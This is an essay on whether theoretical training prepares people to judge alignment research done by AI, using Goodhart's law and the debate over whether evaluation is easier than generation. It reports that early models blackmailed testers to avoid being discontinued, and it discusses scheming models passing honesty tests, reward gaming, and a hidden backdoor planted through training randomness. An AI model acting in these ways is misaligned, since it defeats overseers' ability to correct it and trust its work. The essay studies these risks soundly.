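# Whether theoretical training in AI alignment builds judgment that experiments on current models cannot

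## What judging AI-produced alignment research requires

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to tell whether a particular system does. Some researchers train models to be more honest or search their internals for hidden objectives. Others write plans for controlling systems that do not exist yet and look for flaws in them, and a few prove theorems about idealized agents. Until recently, people did almost all of this work and their colleagues judged the results. AI systems now do a growing share of the research, so judging it makes up more of people's work.

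Researchers disagree about what prepares someone to judge alignment research produced by AI. One group, mostly from the theoretical field of agent foundations, holds that a reviewer needs a conceptual understanding of optimization, deception, and reflective stability (whether a system would keep a goal or safeguard when it modifies or replaces itself), and that experiments on current models do not teach this. Critics answer that people who learn theory without exposure to experiments become confident in mistaken views.

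### How much of the work AI systems do

Most of the figures come from the companies themselves. According to OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), the company now has an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary.

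Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which rated the company's research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4 the AI "leads": it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported that Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from under 1% in February, and over 90% at AL3 ("collaborates") or above. It put no area at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person. The monitoring is meant to catch unsafe actions and does not check the quality of the research. According to Business Today's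 *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also concedes that no standard method for such ratings exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk.

The nearest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley non-profit that assesses AI risk, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as it did a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the speed-up comes from the company's use of its own AI. Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's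 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI speeds up the company's research but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

All these figures describe AI research as a whole, and alignment is a small part of it. In a sample week of July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power behind Anthropic's AI research, but about 12% of the power behind the AI-driven portion. This suggests that safety makes up a larger share of the agents' work than of the company's research overall, though Anthropic warns that compute tracks effort imperfectly.

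### A number, an experiment, or an argument

How hard it is to judge AI-produced alignment research depends on what a reviewer can check it against. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research domains into three kinds on that basis.

In the easiest kind there is a number to raise. An alignment example is "performance gap recovered", a metric that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 to study how a weak supervisor might train a stronger system. A weak model labels some data and a strong model trains on those imperfect labels. Let *w* be the weak model's score, *s* the strong model's score after this training, and *c* the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Then

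performance gap recovered = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*),

so that a value of 1 means the strong model lost nothing by having a poor teacher. AI agents do well at this sort of task. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine of Anthropic's agents recovered 97% of such a gap, where two human researchers had recovered 23%. Anyone can verify that the number went up. Whether a method that raises it would also help people supervise a system cleverer than themselves is a separate matter, and the number does not settle it.

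Most experimental alignment work resembles what Carlsmith calls normal science. Researchers might build a "model organism", a model they have deliberately given a flaw, and test whether a detection method finds the flaw. A reviewer can't judge from any single score whether the experiment was well designed or what it implies for other models. But a reviewer who doubts the interpretation can derive a prediction from it and test that prediction with another experiment. Carlsmith credits the good human record in the sciences to this kind of feedback and to formal methods such as proof. He expects people to evaluate empirical alignment research about as well as they evaluate biology or physics.

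Reviewers of conceptual research can only think about the work and argue over it, because they get no later result that shows whether they were right. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy and futurism. In alignment, he includes threat models, overall strategies, theories of agency, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. He also includes early proposals such as AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues put forward in 2018. In that proposal, two AI systems argue against each other and a human judge picks the winner. Carlsmith thinks humans have a pretty weak record of evaluating such work, given how long disagreements last. Alignment researchers disagree even about which existing alignment research is good, so if the standard is "as good as the best human experts", it is unclear who should decide whether it has been met.

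Researchers can now test some claims about debate and deceptive alignment (the hypothesized case in which a system behaves well in training because it expects to pursue another goal later) that used to be purely theoretical. Under Carlsmith's definition, those claims no longer count as conceptual, because the term covers only research that people must evaluate before any test is available. He assumes that the full path to safe superintelligence will need a good deal of conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that the nearer goal, an AI that does alignment research as well as top human experts, won't require any major conceptual advance that can't be tested.

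He also points out that reviewers of human work usually know that a colleague was mostly trying to produce good research, not to please or fool the reader. Reviewers rarely notice that this knowledge helps them. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI author, so they have to rely more on the text itself.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and the overall safety assessment

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, classifies single tasks rather than whole domains. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, but people can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they can recognise a picture of a bus even though nobody can specify exactly what makes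 it one. The paper's concern is with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgment is also systematically flawed. Its historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. Physicists abandoned the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment and special relativity. Alignment researchers may not get an equivalent correction in time, because deploying a dangerous system could be the experiment that shows they were wrong to judge it safe.

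An overall safety assessment is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A good assessment has to be calibrated, so that the stated confidence matches how often such estimates prove right. To support deployment, it must also show low risk. Two of the tasks that go into the assessment are especially hard to supervise.

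Part of judging AI-produced alignment research is deciding what the measurements mean. Nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm to see what happens, so researchers measure stand-ins such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internals and model organisms. Someone then has to judge how much can be inferred from these about the system itself.

Reviewers of AI-produced alignment research have to combine evidence from papers that may share the same weaknesses. Suppose that ten papers each conclude that a new model is not scheming, and that each has a 30% chance of being misleading (the numbers are only for illustration). If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is about six in a million. But suppose all ten depend on one assumption about how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being false and would make every paper misleading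 if it were. Then the probability that all ten are misleading is at least 10%, and an eleventh paper that depends on the same assumption can't bring it below that. A reviewer who checks each paper carefully and finds no errors can therefore still be far too confident that the model is not scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues sketch how the division of labour might change as automation proceeds:

| Stage | AI agents | People |
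|---|---|---|
| Early | Optimize against alignment metrics; generate test environments; monitor models for misbehaviour | Set targets and research directions; judge whether results hold outside the experiment, whether a model is gaming the metric, and whether the tests cover enough; assemble the overall safety assessment |
| Late | Invent metrics and whole lines of research; propose directions; increasingly assemble the safety assessments | Evaluate the agents' research and assessments; steer at a high level; allocate resources |

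OpenAI describes its own practice as one in which people set priorities and judge results, which fits the early row. In the late row, a human researcher's role is roughly that of a funding body reviewing what a grant produced, and the assessments may use concepts that no person devised. Even in the early row, the agents' work is less clear-cut than it looks. An agent searching for misbehaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript, and those choices influence the larger judgments that people make.

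A dispute over Anthropic's own safety threshold gives a small preview of how hard it may be to judge AI-produced alignment research, even when no one has to follow a superhuman argument. The threshold is the point at which AI assistance doubles the pace of capability progress. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that they already had, though METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a share prospectus on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) found that the survey gave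 little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated.

What a reviewer should learn depends partly on where the difficulty lies. Carlsmith locates most of it in conceptual research and is fairly relaxed about experiments. Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute think experimental work is hard to judge too, because every inference from a stand-in to the real property is a fuzzy judgment. In their view, reviewers of experimental papers therefore need conceptual judgment almost daily. They write that carefully selecting and training judges would help but is probably insufficient, because human judgment is fundamentally limited. They also look to scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people evaluate AI, for instance by splitting a hard question into easier ones. Some of those easier questions would still require judgment,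 such as how relevant a given model organism is to the system under assessment.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research into what agents, goals and optimization are, independent of any particular AI system. Researchers typically ask how an agent can reason about a world that contains it, how it can hold sensible beliefs about mathematical facts it has not yet proved, and when it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. They propose a definition, try to prove something from it, and look for a case where it gives an absurd result. The proofs are precise, but whether the objects in them correspond to anything in a real AI system is a conceptual question in Carlsmith's sense, and much of the argument about the field's worth is about this question.

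The tradition grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out its technical questions in a 2014 research agenda, and Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski later recast many of them as problems of "embedded agency", in which an agent is part of the world it acts on. The institute has since turned mainly to policy and public communication. Researchers outside it work on related questions, including Vanessa Kosoy, who builds on the mathematics of learning, and John Wentworth, who studies which abstractions different minds would converge on. These researchers disagree a good deal and have no shared position on how to train reviewers.

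### The claim in three premises

The case for theoretical training combines three premises, and each could be true while the others are false:

1. Judging superhuman alignment research requires conceptual understanding of optimization, deception and reflective stability.
2. Theoretical training, meaning the study and criticism of concepts, arguments and proofs without running experiments on models, supplies that understanding.
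3. Experiments on current models cannot supply it.

This version of the claim combines arguments from different sources. The closest to it are Wentworth's argument that people cannot judge research they could not have done themselves, and the case for theory that the organizers of the AFFINE seminar, an alignment training programme, make to prospective students.

The premise about what judging requires is about "superhuman" work, whereas Carlsmith's optimism concerns AI at the level of top human experts, which he says is much easier to evaluate than work far above that level. If a superhuman argument used concepts that no person could follow, conceptual understanding might be necessary for a reviewer but not sufficient. The premise about theoretical training is a claim about education, so showing that the subject matter is relevant would not be enough to support it. It needs evidence that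 people with the training judge better than people without it.

The claim that experiments on current models cannot build judgment about alignment is much stronger than the claim that they do not build it by themselves. The weaker claim is only that a researcher who runs experiments and never studies the concepts will miss something. Few experimentalists would dispute that, and it is compatible with an education that mixes the two. The stronger claim is false if experimental work alone has taught even some researchers the understanding in question. Its best support is that current models may lack the properties that matter. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on systems weaker than people, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch, and that such methods may not scale. But the properties that models lack change with each generation, so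 even if the stronger claim was true when deceptive alignment was only a thought experiment, it may not be true of the models researchers study now. Carlsmith adds that experiments can test and improve methods of reviewing research, including conceptual research, whether or not they improve the judgment of the person who runs them.

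## The argument that people cannot judge research they could not do

In the comedy sketch *The Expert*, a client asks an engineer for seven red lines, all perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The engineer explains at length that nobody can draw them, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth (2023) treats this as the default result when people hand over intellectual work they could not do themselves. If an AI did the alignment research, people would be the client, "and probably a very ignorant one". Much of the case that reviewers need a conceptual understanding of their subject depends on this argument.

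### What goes wrong for an ignorant client

The client may misunderstand what the expert is doing and not notice. Wentworth calls this the illusion of transparency and illustrates it with an office scene. Someone asks GPT-3, an early language model, whether people will be happy with the results of an action it proposed. The model predicts what text would follow such a question on the internet, which is neither its best guess at the answer nor an attempt to deceive. A colleague examines the model with interpretability tools (methods for reading what a neural network is computing) and correctly reports that it is only predicting text. Their boss is relieved and wrongly concludes that they can trust the answer because the model isn't trying to deceive them.

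Everything the colleague reported is true, but the boss wrongly assumes that an answer must be either honest or deceptive. This answer has no particular connection to whether the action is a good idea. Wentworth compares the boss to someone who opens up an old-style, hand-built AI program, finds a node labelled "will_kill_humans" set to 99% false, and feels reassured. A programmer chose that label, and it need not match what the program will do. Wentworth guesses that at least 30% of the people who hope to outsource alignment would spot the boss's error, and he expects real errors to be subtler. The example is slightly dated, since companies now train their models to answer questions as well as to continue text. But a reviewer who finds no deception can still conclude too quickly that the answer is reliable.

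Wentworth thinks the sketch is too optimistic because it assumes the client already has a competent and honest expert. In practice the client has to find one. He cites the essayist and investor Paul Graham, who says that car companies run by people with bad taste can't fix their ugly cars by hiring a great designer, because nobody there would recognise one. With an AI, the client chooses which behaviour to train or prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kind more common. Raters who can't tell expert reasoning from a confident imitation will reward both, so their ignorance affects what the AI learns to write well before anyone reviews a finished paper.

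Engineers often overcome their own ignorance by building something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This doesn't help a client who can't see that anything is broken, like the boss in the office scene, who has no failed test to investigate. However, Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that fewer people now expect to have to get alignment right the first time, because AI has improved through a series of models and researchers could correct problems along the way. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, gives an example in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Most of the early models that had been through heavy reinforcement learning would blackmail people in tests to avoid being discontinued. His team made new training data aimed at this sort of misbehaviour, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the measured rate was close to zero.

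People could see those failures in a transcript, so they are weak evidence about failures that people can't see. Leike himself says that alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode". Once people can't follow what models do, he expects progress to feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Dalcy, a commenter on Wentworth's post, suggested making failures visible again by training an AI only on text from before a known breakthrough, such as Claude Shannon's information theory, and checking whether it arrives at the same answer. The evaluator would then know what a good result looks like. Dalcy doubted that there are enough historical cases, or that success on them would carry over to new problems.

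### What the client should learn

Better software might help some clients. Wentworth recalls a story about an aircraft whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side, so pilots kept retracting the gear as they came in to land. A rubber wheel on the gear lever fixed the problem. An interface to an AI could similarly remind people that what the AI says may not match reality. But the designer has to know which mistakes to guard against, so somebody still needs the expertise.

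Wentworth therefore mainly advises the client to learn the subject. He thinks partial knowledge helps roughly in proportion to how much the client has. A boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to catch the error, though not likely enough to be reassuring. He grants that people sometimes know just enough to harm themselves, and he attributes most of those cases to overconfidence. This exception is awkward for defenders of theoretical training, because critics say such training produces overconfidence.

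Wentworth also argues that a client who wants an AI to align systems much smarter than people needs expertise in aligning such systems specifically. He gives little credit for "hacky tricks" that most people expect to fail once AI becomes reasonably intelligent. He advises working on the difficult parts of the problem, so as to know what to ask when an AI claims to have solved them. Even then he expects the client's understanding to be limited, because nobody has a much smarter system to test ideas on, and by the time somebody does it will probably be too late.

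Wentworth restated the point at the end of 2025 in *The Plan − 2025 Update*. He writes that if powerful AI is close, his group will have to outsource some of its work, but human understanding will probably remain the main constraint because people need it "to distinguish slop from actual progress". Slop is work that looks competent but achieves little, and an AI can produce it without intending to mislead. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar argument. They examine a plan in which developers have already confirmed that their research agents are not scheming, and argue that it could still go wrong.

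Nate Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, applies the argument to governments. He imagines that the world has halted AI progress and officials must decide which teams may continue. One team points out how rarely its AI says bad words. Another has tests showing that its model can't deceive people yet, and a third plans to arrange many AIs into a bureaucracy that will solve alignment. Soares expects that the officials "basically just can't" tell which teams to trust. He thinks the right answer is that nobody understands the systems well enough to proceed, but none of the teams proposes it. A regulator will find it hard to keep refusing everyone without being able to say what insight is missing, especially since the people who want to race ahead have money, power and status.

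Soares thinks officials might cope if AI were a mature science. Several teams would have proved that they understood existing systems, for example by hand-writing small programs that do part of what trained networks do, or by predicting strange failures before anyone found them through trial and error. They would have competing theories of how AI minds will work at larger scale, and officials could listen to what the scientists agreed on. This suggests that a client needs less expertise when experts check one another. Wentworth accepts this too, and gives the example of medicine, where placebos easily fool patients but other doctors have at least a vague idea of which treatments shouldn't work at all.

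### How much a better reviewer helps

A made-up example makes the stakes easier to see. Suppose an AI writes 100 research proposals, of which 10 are sound, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the sound ones. If the reviewer also accepts 20% of the flawed ones, 9 sound proposals and 18 flawed ones get through, so only a third of the accepted work is sound. If the reviewer accepts just 5% of the flawed ones, the 9 sound proposals have 4.5 flawed ones for company on average, and two thirds of the accepted work is sound. In general, let *b* be the share of proposals that are sound, *t* the rate at which the reviewer accepts sound ones, and *f* the rate at which the reviewer accepts flawed ones. Then

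share of accepted proposals that are sound = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Nearly all the gain here comes from rejecting flawed work. A reviewer who accepted every sound proposal but still let through 20% of the flawed ones would raise the share of accepted proposals that are sound from 33% to only 36%, because there are nine flawed proposals for every sound one. This supports Wentworth's emphasis on knowing how plausible work fails. It also shows why his client can't iterate, since the weaker reviewer believes in all 27 of the proposals they accepted.

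The quality of the AI's proposals also matters. In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson suspected that the exact level of human understanding matters less than which expert people manage to summon. If half the proposals were sound, even the weaker reviewer would accept 45 sound ones and 10 flawed ones, or 82% sound. But if developers trained the AI on this reviewer's approval and it got better at writing flawed proposals that the reviewer likes, the same formula could count against Hobson's view. With *b* back at 10% and *f* at 50%, only one accepted proposal in six would be sound.

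### Whether checking is easier than producing

In the most popular reply to the post, Jonathan Paulson said that Wentworth's argument "proves way too much". He argued that people outsource intellectual work all the time because it is often easier to be confident that work is right than to do it. Tim Cook could not design an iPhone alone, and neither could anyone else. Paulson expected AI researchers to use an AI's alignment ideas as they would a paper from another lab, which might be irrelevant, wrong or even malicious, but might also contain something they would have struggled to think of.

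Wentworth answered that most successful outsourcing falls into a few types. Sometimes the client could have done the work, as his former boss at a software start-up could. Sometimes the client only needs to keep up appearances, or the product is so standardized, like a simple will, that it needs little original thought. For the iPhone, he said the test is whether a leader could have done any given piece of the work, down to the standard parts. He guessed that Steve Jobs could and that Cook can't, and used this to explain why Apple has not had a comparable success since. The guess has no evidence behind it and does little to answer Paulson.

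A commenter called DirectedEvolution pointed out that people with no expertise can recognise many results that only experts can produce. President Kennedy could have offered a reward for a moon landing without knowing any rocket engineering, because everyone would see the astronauts land and come home. Wentworth mostly agreed, and DirectedEvolution accepted that alignment has no comparably visible sign of success and that bad solutions can look convincing. So their disagreement is less about outsourcing in general than about how much alignment research resembles the moon landing, which is close to Carlsmith's question of what a reviewer can check the work against.

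Simon Fischer, another commenter, asked why a client can't click around in a piece of software to see whether it works. Wentworth mentioned his uncle, who runs a septic business and paid for a customer-tracking app that is a mess. Fischer replied that you don't have to know how to code to notice that. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle could not afford to pay one developer after another until he found a good one. Fischer thought this was a practical difficulty that couldn't support such a general claim. By the end, Wentworth was confident that the problem is real and that outsourcing alignment to AI is a central example of it, but less confident that he had explained why it happens.

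Leike had set out the opposing principle in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), when he worked at OpenAI. He wrote that "evaluation is easier than generation" and expected this to hold for alignment research. He repeated the claim in an interview with 80,000 Hours the next year. He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. His most relevant example is an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where separate committees reviewed the same papers. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

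That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees are right, since two committees with the same training may well share a blind spot. Leike claims only that the reviewers can recognise a paper good enough for NeurIPS, and he leaves open whether such papers advance knowledge.

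Leike also acknowledges exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a scribble is yours. Buyers can't test nutritional supplements without laboratory equipment, and many on the market are poor. An author who wants to mislead can make checking much harder. For example, a malicious AI could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know of the trick would miss it. He also says that if reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the flaw. The last two exceptions are worrying because they resemble the situation of someone reviewing a powerful AI's alignment research.

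Changing the form of the work can make it easier to check than to produce. When Leike used the handwriting example in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a listener pointed out that digital signatures are the opposite, because anyone can verify one but forging one without the key is very hard. In his 2022 post, Leike suggests asking an AI for mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and discarding any other work that people can't rigorously evaluate. This would protect a reviewer who knows that the work is beyond them, but not one like the boss in Wentworth's example, who thought he had understood it.

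Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), where he named it as his main difference from Paul Christiano, one of the developers of reinforcement learning from human feedback. He thinks the intuition that checking is easier comes partly from computer scientists' familiarity with NP, a class of problems for which a computer can quickly verify a proposed solution. A large sudoku is an example. Most computer scientists believe that solutions to some of these problems are much harder to find than to verify. But Wentworth points out that NP includes only problems that are easy to check, so it gives no evidence about whether alignment is one of them.

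Checking research can also be easier than producing it and still be too unreliable. The weaker reviewer in the made-up example might need an hour to check a proposal that would have taken a year to write, and would still pass two flawed proposals for every sound one. The evidence from sports and conferences mostly concerns the effort of checking compared with producing, but a reviewer of safety research needs a low rate of accepted errors.

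Vanessa Kosoy, who works on agent foundations herself, partly sides with the critics in a later review of the post. She thinks Wentworth neglects the principle that "validation is easier than generation". If it were mostly false, she argues, someone who fully solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and she doubts that is so. Leike had made the same argument. But she shares some of Wentworth's worries. Even if developers trained an AI to explain its answers as helpfully as possible, people who know little about alignment couldn't tell whether that training had worked for alignment research. She expects some benefit from outsourcing if developers go one step at a time, reflect at length on each proposal, and have strong guardrails against superhuman deception, though nobody yet knows how to build such guardrails.

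Another objection, from the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, was that people too incompetent to recognise a good idea will also fail to solve alignment without AI, so the argument is no reason to prefer human research. Wentworth answered that people can gain expertise, and that those who want to hand the problem to AI are usually trying to avoid studying it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said this didn't describe him. He wants people to do alignment research now, partly so that they will be better able to automate it later, and Wentworth called him a good role model.

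The two sides agree more than the titles of their posts suggest. Leike argued in 2026 that people will be able to follow a human-level automated researcher because alignment is "our domain of expertise after all". That is Wentworth's condition for successful outsourcing, that the client could have done the work. They still disagree about whether today's researchers have the right expertise, and for how long an AI's work will stay within it. In the comments on Wentworth's post, aysja doubted that an AI would ever be clever enough to solve new scientific problems but not to deceive its reviewers. Leike thinks the transition will be gradual, though he concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on supervising hard, fuzzy tasks and that research taste may be hard to automate.

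### From expertise to theory

Wentworth's claim that a reviewer must know the subject supports theoretical training only if experiments on current models cannot teach that subject. Wentworth does favour theory, and in the 2025 update he argues that engineering usually goes well where the theory is already solid. But theorists also lack a superhuman system to test, so they have to guess whether such a system will satisfy the assumptions of their theorems.

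The boss's mistake doesn't show which training is better. To avoid it, he needed to know that a language model like GPT-3 produces likely text whether or not it is true, which anybody who has trained one learns quickly. He also needed the habit of asking how else a reassuring result could mislead him. Wentworth expects people to get this habit from thinking about the ways alignment can fail, and he may be right, but a good experimenter who has been fooled by a few of their own results might learn it too.

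Wentworth and Soares both see a role for experiments. The 2025 update describes checking mathematics against ordinary physical systems such as gases. One of its two lines of research involves training neural networks on data from the physical world and looking for recurring representations inside them. Soares calls the empirical study of today's networks "an important foundation stone" for a future science of artificial minds, and the teams he would trust have demonstrated their abilities on real systems. Wentworth's and Soares's arguments support an education that includes theory, but they give much less support to the claim that experiments can't build the same judgment.

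The argument also applies to students. Leike wrote in 2022 that conceptual insights are "always on shaky ground" without theorems or empirical evidence behind them. Like Carlsmith, he noted how little alignment researchers agree on which work is good. If it takes expertise to recognise an expert, a beginner learning alignment theory has the same problem as Graham's car company, and has to choose a teacher without being able to tell whether a confident theorist is a good one.

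## Optimization: what theory tells a reviewer about measured success

Reviewers of safety research often have to interpret an improved score. For example, an AI agent might try many training methods and report the one that most improved a model's score on an honesty test. The reviewer then has to decide whether the model became more honest or only better at the test.

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law is too general to help a reviewer much, because researchers are trying to improve nearly every safety score they report.

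### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which a measure can diverge from a goal. Garrabrant, one of the researchers behind "embedded agency", first proposed the list in 2017.

The regressional form occurs whenever a score is the goal plus some noise. Suppose a lab tries fifty training methods and keeps the one with the highest honesty score. The winner is probably better than most of the others, but it probably also had some luck with the questions, so its true honesty is likely lower than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect is unavoidable because every inexact measure produces it. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), call it the easiest form to beat: "just use Bayes". Both can be right, because the shortfall always occurs, but someone who knows how noisy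 the score is can allow for it in advance.

In the extremal form, selection pushes a system into a region where the old relation between score and goal no longer holds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example involving a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores, even when they are far longer than any in that data. Sometimes the learned relation was too simple from the start, and ordinary cases didn't reveal the error. In other cases the relation changes past some point, as when a gauge under-reads winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply as a system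 scales up.

The causal form arises when people change the score in a way that bypasses the goal. Suppose developers notice that honest models often say "I'm not sure", and they train a model to say it more. The model needn't become more honest, because the phrase was a result of honesty and not a cause of it. The phrase would still have been a useful sign of honesty if the developers had only compared existing models, without training any of them to say it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the simpler case of a teacher who alters students' grades to raise them.

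The adversarial form involves another agent with a goal of its own. A scheming model might recognise an honesty test and answer honestly because it expects developers to deploy models that pass. Manheim and Garrabrant also count "cobra effects" as adversarial. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A model with no hidden goal that earns reward by exploiting a flaw in a test is more like the cobra breeders than the schemer. So is an AI trained on reviewers' approval, if it learns to write papers that merely look right.

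These forms often occur together, but they call for different evidence. More test questions reduce the effect of luck on a score, but they won't expose a phrase the model has learned to repeat, and a scheming model could pass them all. A reviewer who suspects only that a score is "Goodharted" doesn't yet know what evidence to request from the researchers.

### When the error is normal

The regressional form is simple enough to work out in full. Let *V* be the true value of a method, *E* the error in measuring it, and *U* = *V* + *E* its score. Suppose that *V* and *E* are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A method with true value *v* needs an error of exactly *u* − *v* to score *u*, so among methods that score *u*, the density of the true value is proportional to

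exp(−*v*²/2) × exp(−(*u* − *v*)²/2) = exp(−(*v* − *u*/2)²) × exp(−*u*²/4).

The last factor doesn't depend on *v*. The rest is a bell curve centred on *u*/2 with variance 1/2, so the expected true value is half the score. If the variances differ and both means are zero, the expected true value is the score multiplied by Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*E*)).

A method that scores 3 therefore has an expected true value of 1.5 and about a 98% chance of being better than average. Choosing from more methods widens the gap between score and true value, but the true value still rises. The highest-scoring of 100 methods will on average score about 3.5 and have a true value of about 1.8, while the highest-scoring of 10,000 will score about 5.4 and have a true value of about 2.7. If this were the only problem, a reviewer should mark down every reported gain and still prefer the method with the highest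 score.

### When the error has heavy tails

That advice depends on the shape of the error. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Financial returns are a familiar example. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with such errors, selecting ever harder on the score can end up achieving nothing. Their theorem about selection has four conditions:

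- The value *V* and the error *E* are independent.
- *V* has a finite mean.
- *E* is "subexponential": for large *x*, the sum of two independent errors exceeds *x* about twice as often as a single error does. In practice, a very large sum nearly always comes from one huge error and not from two moderate ones.
- The tail of *V* is sufficiently lighter than the tail of *E*. Formally, for some *p* > 1, the ratio *t*<sup>*p*</sup> · P(*V* > *t*) / P(*E* > *t*) goes to zero as *t* grows.

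Under these conditions, as the threshold *t* rises, the expected value of the options that score at least *t* approaches the average value of all options. In the limit, choosing an option for its high score is no better on average than choosing one at random.

Suppose, for example, that *V* is still standard normal but the error follows a power law, so that the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³ for any *x* above 1. The chance of an error above 10 is then one in a thousand, while the chance that value and error both exceed 5 is about two in a billion. If an option scores 10, most of that score therefore almost certainly comes from error. With normal errors, it is instead about ten billion times more likely that value and error both exceed 5 than that the error alone exceeds 10.

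Moderate selection still helps in this example, because a higher *V* always makes it easier to clear a threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected value climbs from the average to a peak, then sinks back towards the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a matching result in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024): when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. But as long as the error is independent of the value, selection by threshold can't push the expected value below the average of the pool. If a method makes a model worse than before any optimization, independent error isn't enough to explain it.

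Kwa and colleagues also prove a contrasting theorem. If the error is independent and its tail falls off fast enough, as a normal distribution's does, and *V* has a finite mean and no upper limit, then the expected value grows without limit as selection gets stricter.

The result matters for a common safeguard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Kwa and colleagues show that if the reward is heavy-tailed, some models can get arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original. Such a model almost always answers normally but very occasionally produces something with an extremely high score. This proof doesn't require the error to be independent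 of the value. It shows only that such models exist, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may not find them.

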